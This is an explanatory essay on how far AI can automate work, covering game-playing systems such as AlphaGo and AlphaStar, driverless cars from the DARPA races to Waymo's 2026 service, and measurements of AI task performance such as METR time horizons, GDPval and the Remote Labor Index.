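In *StarCraft II*, a real-time war game, players see only the parts of the map near their own forces and have to scout or guess the rest, whereas Go players see the whole board. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar (2019) to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to place it above 84 per cent of ranked players. DeepMind then ran a league in which many versions played one another, some of them trained specifically to find the others' weaknesses. The final version of AlphaStar was better than 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

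AlphaStar learned to play *StarCraft* without the exact lookahead that AlphaGo relied on, so a program can learn a tacit skill without seeing the whole state of the game. Human examples mattered more than they had in Go, though, probably because an untrained program making random moves in *StarCraft* almost never finds a sensible plan.

### Whose rules do the machines follow?

In the late 2010s economists disagreed about why machines could do some non-routine tasks, though few denied that they could. Autor argued that human behaviour in these tasks already follows rules, which people "tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand", and that learning machines infer those rules.

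Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argues that a task can be automated even if people cannot state the rules they use, because many machines find rules that people do not follow. His main example is AlphaGo's move 37, a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Human players had long considered such a move bad at that stage of the game, but AlphaGo played it and won.

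The two explanations imply different limits on automation. If Autor is right, a machine needs many records of people doing the task well, and would have trouble getting much better than those people. If Susskind is right, it can learn without human examples as long as it has some way to check whether a result is good.

Move 37 is weaker evidence than Susskind suggests, because the program that played it had started by imitating experts. AlphaGo Zero is a much cleaner test. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it after training for less than a day. If playing well meant recovering the experts' hidden rules, the network that predicted their moves better should have won.

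Some of the evidence from the same experiments supports Autor's view. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, though it later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown, so people and machines had evidently both found things that are true of Go. In the first AlphaGo, the network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger network that had improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one.

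Susskind's other main example is a program that identified skin cancer from photographs as accurately as dermatologists, after training on about 129,000 past cases. He is right that there is no reason to think its rules resemble a doctor's, but that doesn't show that they differ. Where the training labels come from doctors, the program is learning to give doctors' answers, however it reaches them.

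Susskind is right on the point that matters most for employment: machines can sometimes do a task even when nobody can put its rules into words. Autor's account describes how engineers often get started, especially where rewards are rare, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Instead of Polanyi's question, whether anyone can state the rules, the results suggest asking whether there are many examples of the task done well and whether a person or program can reliably recognise a good result. A task that meets either condition is a candidate for automation, and a strong one if it meets both.

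Susskind proposes sorting tasks by whether they are "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do them by following some routine, even if no person works that way. This is more accurate than the 2003 definition but harder to use. Autor, Levy and Murnane could score thousands of occupations for routine work from a government handbook, before seeing which jobs would shrink. No handbook records whether a task has a routine that nobody has found yet. Susskind concludes that if many non-routine tasks can be automated too, far less work remains for displaced people than economists had assumed.

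### What games have that jobs lack

Games have several features that make learning unusually easy, and most jobs lack at least some of them, so a machine that masters Go is not necessarily close to doing a job.

Perhaps the most important advantage was a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules exactly, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move in training, and the table above shows how much lookahead added to its strength. A solicitor has no such simulator, and cannot try many versions of a letter on the other side to see which gets the best settlement.

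Games also have a clear score. The winner in Go is decided by counting points, whereas there is no agreed measure of a good lesson or a well-run department, and the consequences may take years to appear. Even when the score is clear, learning can be very hard if points come rarely, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

AlphaGo Zero could also keep retrying, because losing a million games used only electricity and computer time. In real work, a mistake can injure someone or lose a customer. Driving, the economists' standard example of a non-routine task, is an obvious case.

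The volume of practice is also far more than a person could manage. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. People learn from much less practice, partly because they use what they already know. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a new player of *Breakout* already knows how a ball bounces off a wall.

Engineers can sometimes make a job more like a game, as Kiva did by limiting its warehouse robots to moving identical racks across a flat floor. This requires rebuilding the workplace, which takes money and time.

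### How much of the gap had closed by 2026?

DeepMind first applied the method to subjects that already resembled games. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, learned to prove mathematical statements in a formal language. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so the program has exact rules, can find out whether it succeeded, and can try again without penalty. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaEvolve does something similar with computer code, which a machine can run and measure. It found a new way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.

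The need for separate practice on every task has weakened most. DeepMind's AlphaZero could already learn Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi with a single method, though it trained separately on each. General models such as Google's Gemini go much further. Their developers first train them on huge amounts of text, images and code that people produced, then use reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that can be checked. The first stage resembles Autor's account of machine learning and the second resembles Susskind's, and the original AlphaGo went through the two stages in the same order. Hassabis confirms that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. One version reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

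A general model can start acting in a game or a piece of software from a description in words, which no Atari network could do. An early example came in May 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, an adventure game that requires planning over many hours. It needed several hundred hours of play, and a programmer had built tools that passed it information about the game. The web is also full of guides to *Pokémon*, so the game was already familiar. But Gemini had not played millions of practice games first, and it was the same general model that people were using to write emails and code.

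General models change how fast automation can reach new tasks. When every skill needed its own system and years of research, machines could take over only a few kinds of task at a time. A general model still needs an enormous amount of training, but its developer pays for that once and can then offer the model to every occupation. An improvement in the model may therefore affect accountants, translators and programmers in the same month.

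Developers can also build simulators for office work. In a practice copy of an accounts program or a web shop, a model can make mistakes thousands of times without harming anyone, and the developer can write an automatic check that the books balance at the end. An anxious patient or a year-long negotiation is much harder to simulate.

Science lies somewhere in between. Hassabis describes an AI "co-scientist" that arrived at the same hypothesis about antibiotic resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. The researchers could recognise the answer because they had already tested it in the laboratory. Somebody still has to run the experiment for an untested hypothesis, and that takes as long as it did before.

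## How did driving go from beyond computers to a paid driverless service?

A perfect simulator and harmless mistakes helped machines learn Go, but driving offers neither. Economists also used driving as their example of what computers could not do. In 2003, Autor and colleagues classed it as non-routine and quoted Polanyi's remark that "schooling in the theory of the motorcar" cannot replace a driver's skill.

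Two of the three authors, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, went further in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They ranked tasks from arithmetic, which computers do easily, to recognising patterns, which they thought people would keep doing. Their example, quoted in the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, is a driver turning left against oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the size and position of cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and a traffic policeman, and work out which are a danger. Levy and Murnane thought putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations.

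This accurately described 2004. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who admired the book, took it to mean that driving would remain a human task for the foreseeable future, and Susskind uses the 2003 version as an example of economists underestimating machines. The exception for structured situations proved important because the company that got furthest began by making driving more structured. It mapped every street in a small area and kept its cars inside that area.

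### Three races

DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the first self-driving vehicle to cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert. On 13 March 2004 fifteen finalists set out from Barstow in California for Primm in Nevada. Nobody won the prize. The best vehicle got about seven miles along the roughly 150-mile course, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007).

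DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005 with a $2 million prize. Of the 195 teams that entered, five finished the 132-mile course (DARPA, 2014). Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour.

DARPA moved its third race, on 3 November 2007, to a disused air force base and added traffic. The cars had to merge, overtake, park and get through junctions among other vehicles, some driven by people. DARPA counted 89 applicant teams, and six cars finished. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won in just over four hours.

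In less than four years, the best cars had gone from failing on an empty desert road to coping with staged city traffic. Anyone who extrapolated from this progress would have expected driverless taxis too soon, because the course was closed to the public and had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and each car had to complete it only once.

### Google's project and the promises for 2020

Google hired several of the people behind the winning cars and started its own project in 2009. Google's founders set the team two targets. The first was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. The second was to complete ten routes of 100 miles each around the San Francisco Bay Area, including the switchbacks of Lombard Street. If the person behind the wheel touched the brakes, the run did not count. The team needed a year and a half.

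A few years later the cars had driven half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice as far as an average American drives between crashes. But they had a person ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that on its own the car could drive about 50,000 freeway miles before making a major mistake. If every such mistake meant a crash, the car would have had to drive five times as far between mistakes to match an average driver, even on the simplest kind of road.

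In 2015 Google let a blind man ride through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel. Around then Chris Urmson, one of the project's leaders, said he wanted to finish by 2020, so that his sons would never need a driving licence. 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)* reported that Raj Rajkumar, who ran a rival programme at Carnegie Mellon, thought fully autonomous cars were still 10 to 20 years from going on sale.

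Much of the industry sided with Urmson. Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021, General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019, and in April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. All three companies missed these dates.

One cause of the delay was a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road while the safety driver was looking elsewhere. The economist John Quiggin (2020) argued in *Driving across the uncanny valley* that inattention is a general problem with cars that almost drive themselves. As the software improves, the person has less to do and becomes worse at watching for the rare moment when it fails. On this view, companies cannot reach a driverless car through gradual improvement alone, and at some point have to take the person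 out.

Waymo, the company that Google's project had become, first offered rides without a safety driver to a small group of users in the suburbs of Phoenix. In October 2020 it opened the driverless service there to the public. Driverless taxis had arrived in the year Urmson named, but only in one sunny part of Arizona with wide, flat roads, so his sons would still have needed licences.

### How the car drives itself

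In Levy and Murnane's left turn, the car waits at a junction with a vehicle coming the other way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds of sensor. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the shape and distance of objects to within millimetres. Cameras pick out colours and writing, such as a red light or a street sign. Radar measures speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust, where cameras fail. An accurate, stored three-dimensional map of the street already contains the lanes and kerbs, so the computer can use its processing power on whatever has changed.

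Neural networks then combine these inputs to identify who is on the road and predict what each of them will do. Suppose the oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second. If it keeps going, it will reach the junction in four seconds, so if the turn takes five, the planning software should wait. But the other car may be indicating, or slowing for a pedestrian, so the software has to consider several things each road user in view might do. It chooses a path that is safe across the likely possibilities, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

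Before the car moves, a separate system checks whether the proposed path is physically possible and legal, and can block it. For unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic, Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini, which can interpret images and text. This model is too slow to steer the car, so it passes hints to the faster system.

When the software cannot settle on a plan, the car contacts a remote assistant, a member of staff who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route but does not steer.

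Companies disagree on how much of this is necessary. Tesla uses cameras without detailed maps and relies mainly on one large network that turns images directly into steering, which makes its cars much cheaper. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that such single systems add risk, because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot try again. He was criticising competitors, but Waymo's record up to 2026 gives his argument some weight.

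### Why rare situations took most of the time

By 2010 Google's cars could already handle ordinary driving, but rare situations took another decade. A reader of Quiggin's post who had worked on a self-driving project in the years of the desert races commented that the last 1 per cent takes "the other 99% of the work". Another commenter listed situations that no one knew how to compute: construction workers waving cars through, a man in a reflective vest stopping traffic at a green light, and lanes that drivers have improvised in snow. That reader would be surprised to see cars match people in all conditions this century.

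Learning to handle rare events is slow because each kind comes up so seldom. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, and each happens once in a million miles. A car then meets one every 1,000 miles on average, which is far too often to ignore. But a developer whose cars have driven a million miles has seen each kind only about once, which is too little to learn from or test on. Google's project took about six years to reach its first million miles. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars drove two and a half million miles a week in California alone.

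According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo's cars took ten years to drive their first 10 million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo also drives tens of billions of miles in simulation. Replaying a recorded drive is of little use because the other cars don't respond to what the software does. In a better simulator, the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, so engineers can stage a driver cutting across three lanes thousands of times. This gives driving software some of the freedom to retry that made Go easy for computers to learn. But the simulated traffic only imitates how people drive, and Waymo maintains that there is no substitute for driverless miles on real roads.

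A crash in San Francisco shows how a sensible rule can fail in a rare case. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as a car usually should after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because she was underneath it.

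Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented its technology's safety. Cruise, which had hundreds of cars and had received permission to expand, halted its driverless cars throughout the United States. About a year later, in December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion.

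### The service in late 2026

Ashraf (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* that Waymo's fleet had passed 3,000 vehicles by February 2026. In September, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo may serve only part of a city. In October, its Las Vegas service area was 24 square miles.

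The most detailed figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, went through its data for the third quarter of 2026:

| Waymo in California | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides in September | 1,528,823 |
| Rides in the quarter | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
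| Miles with no rider on board | 47.9 per cent |
| Remote-assistance stops | 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions | 6.0 per million miles |

September was a record, 50 per cent above a year earlier. The quarter as a whole was 3 per cent below the one before, because July and August were weak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return to them only at the end of July. Cars that cannot use freeways are slow on long trips, and Hubbard thinks this explains the dip.

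The empty miles matter more for the economics. Their share had been 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. All taxis drive some distance without a passenger, but in this case the fleet grew while rides did not. Hubbard suggests that Waymo had more cars on the road than demand required, or was positioning them for new areas, but the data are not enough to confirm either explanation.

The rate of remote assistance per mile was the same in both quarters, so by this measure the cars did not become more independent over the summer. They needed little help, however. If each of the quarter's 161,824 stops took two minutes of a person's time, the total would be the work of about ten full-time staff, and at ten minutes each it would be about fifty. Staff also have to be on duty when no car needs them, so the real number is higher, but it is still far below one person per car.

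Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, and removed the monitors from some of them in January 2026. Musk had wanted 500 cars by the end of 2025. About 20 were running without supervision in June 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). Texas had registered 42 robotaxis from Tesla and 577 from Waymo.

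Tesla's unsupervised mileage then grew faster, from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, still counted only 34 cars for the company's whole Houston area. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles without specifying whether that included supervised ones. Kothari cites a fleet of more than 1,300, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

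Baidu, China's largest operator, had its Apollo Go service in 30 cities by October 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The count includes cities where it was still testing, such as London. Apollo Go's cars drove 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) worldwide in the third quarter, less than Waymo's drove in California alone. The service was running without drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai, and doubled its Dubai fleet during the quarter.

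### Are the cars safer than people?

The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). It covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

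Waymo (2026) has since extended the analysis to 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It found 82 per cent (841) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 actual crashes against an expected 1,026. There were 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The human crash figures are usually the weak point in such comparisons, because Waymo has to report its crashes, whereas people often settle theirs without calling the police. Kusano and colleagues therefore raised the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. If police miss about a third of injury crashes, which is close to the US road safety agency's estimate, leaving out that correction would turn an 82 per cent reduction into one of about 73 per cent, which is still large. Insurance claims avoid the problem because people who want compensation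 report their crashes. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study 25.3 million miles of its driving and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

A car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, but nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have nobody in the car. This also makes Waymo's overall injury rate look better than it should. It cannot explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car, and those are just as good.

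The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, some of them in old cars. A sober professional in a new car would do better, so the reduction from replacing a taxi driver is probably smaller than 82 per cent. And 270 million miles is still too few to compare deaths, because American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, which implies only about three over that distance.

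The California regulator's rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles looks bad beside these figures only because it includes any contact, however slight. Hubbard notes that it was the lowest rate in the seven quarters available, and that collisions fell from 291 to 201 while mileage grew by 18 per cent.

These results apply only to Waymo. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), but no comparison as detailed as Kusano's supports the figure. Tesla's Austin cars had 17 known accidents between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor on board, as 刘 reports from federal data. Two of them caused minor injuries.

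### Trucks

Many engineers expected trucks to become driverless before taxis, because long-distance trucks spend most of their time on motorways, which have no pedestrians or junctions. A company can also choose one busy route, map it thoroughly and leave the city streets at each end to human drivers. But a loaded truck needs much more road to stop than a car, so its sensors have to detect a stranded vehicle from much farther away. At motorway speed, it also cannot simply stop when the software is unsure.

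Waymo set its truck programme aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer, at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora also had to argue with regulators for permission to use flashing lights, because a driverless truck has nobody to set out the warning triangles that American law requires when a truck breaks down.

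### How long it took

Counting from the 2007 race, the first good demonstration in traffic, the delays run as follows:

| Event | Date | Years since the 2007 race |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger rides alone on public roads in Austin | October 2015 | 8 |
| Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | 13 |
| Paid driverless rides allowed across San Francisco at all hours | August 2023 | 16 |
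| 1.5 million rides in a month in California | September 2026 | 19 |

It took thirteen years to get from demonstration to public service, and six more to reach a dozen or so cities. By then Waymo's cars were driving at a rate of about 133 million miles a year in California, or 0.04 per cent of the state's total of more than 300 billion. Their mileage nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If it kept doubling every year, Waymo would reach a tenth of the state's driving in about eight years. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, as September's rides did, it would take nearly fourteen.

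For people who think automation is outrunning workers, the important fact is that computers can now drive at all. Careful economists had used driving to explain what computers could not do, but within 17 years driverless cars were an ordinary paid service, and on Waymo's record its cars drive more safely than the average person. Rajkumar's cautious 2015 forecast was closer to the truth than those of the car companies. The commenter who doubted that cars would match people in all conditions this century may still be right, since Waymo's cars stay within service areas that the company has mapped.

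Sceptics can point to the delay, but they sometimes misdescribe it as slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability spreads slowly through an economy, and only the years since 2020 are a clear example of that. For most of the thirteen years before, the cars were not good enough to run without a person, although an impressive demonstration had made them look closer to ready than they were.

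The need to buy cars, build depots and win permission city by city has slowed Waymo since 2020, but a program that drafts contracts needs none of these things. The earlier delay arose because rare mistakes were too dangerous to allow, and a similar delay could occur in any job where that is true, such as prescribing drugs.

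## How much of today's work can AI do, and how fast is that growing?

Driving is only one task, and it took thirteen years to go from a good demonstration to a public service. To judge the claim about speed, we need to know what share of all paid work machines can now do and how quickly it is rising. Some researchers estimate this by going through a list of occupations and judging on paper which tasks a machine could do. Others give real work to AI systems and have people grade the results.

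### Scoring occupations on paper

The most quoted estimate in this debate is that 47 per cent of American employment is at high risk of automation. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They started with 702 occupations in O*NET, the US government's successor to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O*NET ratings of things they thought were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and counted those with a probability of automation above 70 per cent as high risk.

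Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do at some point, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not forecast job losses, though many people read their estimate as a forecast.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in 2016 that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. They used a survey that asked individual workers what they did. People with the same job title do quite different things, and many bookkeepers also meet clients or work in teams. Once they allowed for this, most workers had a middling risk and few passed the 70 per cent cut-off for high risk. So a good part of the gap between their estimate and the earlier one of 47 per cent comes from where the cut-off falls. A later OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, which used similar methods, estimated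 14 per cent.

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD compared the older scores with changes in employment between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in all the countries they studied, by 18 per cent in low-risk occupations and 6 per cent in high-risk ones. The scores therefore helped somewhat in ranking occupations but were little use for predicting how many jobs would disappear.

Even the ranking has dated badly in places. Frey and Osborne gave writers and application software developers about a 4 per cent chance of automation, and graphic designers 8 per cent, because those jobs need originality. Language models are now good at writing and programming, and the newer scores put writers near the top. The 89 per cent they gave taxi drivers looks good now, though no driverless taxi carried the public at the time.

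The best-known newer scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues, several of them then at OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 went through O*NET's tasks and marked a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes at the same quality. They separated tasks where the model could do this alone from those where it would need extra software.

Suppose a paralegal's job has 20 tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for 4 of them, it would need extra software to do so for another 8, and AI would not help with the remaining 8. The job's exposure is 20 per cent if only the first group counts, 40 per cent if the second group counts for half, and 60 per cent if both groups count fully. Eloundou and colleagues reported all three measures. By the middle measure, about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth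 of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with more than half exposed.

A task that takes half as long still needs a person, so a high score can mean that AI will help a worker or replace one. *AI & Jobs*, the campaign group TechEquity's review of 28 widely cited studies, objects to three assumptions: that an AI model or a non-expert can judge whether AI could do a task in a real workplace, that a job is a collection of separate tasks, and that an employer will replace a worker whose tasks AI can do. Thirteen of the studies predict or find significant displacement, and more than half of those used an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity wants to calm fears about AI and picked its sample from the news, but studies do make these assumptions.

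Radiology is the standard example of the third assumption failing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about the technology, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) counts more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance. But radiologists are now in short supply. Their job also includes checking scans against the patient's history, deciding what is urgent and signing the report. An ageing population also needs more scans.

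### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI models can do by giving them tasks that people have also done, most of which involve software. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR timed the people. They had up to eight hours and earned bonuses for speed or success. METR then took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so that one very slow worker would not distort the result.

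Each model then tries each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h. When t equals h the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. It isn't the time for which the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

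The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and nearly two hours for the company's o3 in spring 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

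A model that succeeds half the time is not much use unless someone checks its work, so METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds four times in five. For Opus 4.6 this was only about an hour. Putting the two figures into the formula gives b of a little under 0.6, and rough values for other levels of reliability follow:

| Chance of success | Length of task (human time), Claude Opus 4.6 |
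|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 40 hours |
| 50 per cent | 12 hours |
| 80 per cent | 1 hour |
| 90 per cent | 15 minutes |
| 95 per cent | 4 minutes |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. More recently it has doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. The trend is better established than any single horizon. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

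The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. He could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which might also affect the doubling time.

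Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive and the later growth more so, since horizons have kept growing at least as fast over the harder range.

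In November 2026 METR updated its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continues for some abilities, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As in the games, training works best where a computer can check the result, which it cannot do for a research plan.

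### Why long jobs go wrong

Many jobs consist of a long chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If an agent (an AI model that carries out a series of actions by itself) gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, the chance is below 1 per cent. To finish nine in ten such jobs without a mistake, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

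Checking an agent's work as it goes makes it much more likely to complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. If something catches nine out of ten mistakes as they happen and lets the agent try the step again, a step goes wrong for good only about once in 900 times, and the chance of finishing all 100 rises to about 90 per cent. Automatic tests can check a programmer's work at little cost, but checking legal advice may mean paying another lawyer.

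Accumulated mistakes only partly explain why AI fails at tasks, however. If Opus 4.6 made mistakes at a constant rate and failed half its 12-hour tasks, it would complete about 94 per cent of one-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 40-hour ones. METR's curve implies that it completes about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and a third of 40-hour ones. So the model must be failing some short tasks because it cannot do them at all, and correcting many of its own mistakes on long ones.

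### Two tests on paid work

Software is a small part of the economy, but two other tests cover a wider range of office and creative work. *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes one of them, GDPval. OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or making a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or call a tie.

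In the first results, from 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent by December (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*), and the best model in a later update reached about 74 per cent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which rates models against one another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in June 2026 with 1,890 points, but this score does not measure how often the model would beat a person.

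The Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had sold. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total and involving over 6,000 hours of work. They include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models, data analysis and games. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth about $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the client originally received, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

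When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* followed the score up to Claude Fable 5, and Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, passes on the newest figures from Anthropic:

| Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release, late 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
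| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score has doubled about every three months, but it cannot do so for much longer because it cannot pass 100 per cent. Some of the early rise came from giving the agents better tools. The Center for AI Safety now lets each agent use more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticises the work until it is good enough or the budget runs out.

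In December 2025, published results showed AI matching professionals on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks but on less than 3 per cent of freelance projects. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the gap comes mostly from the kind of work tested. GDPval asks largely for documents, and language models are at their best with text. Many freelance projects require the agent to operate design or video software and notice when something looks wrong. GPT-5.5, for instance, delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

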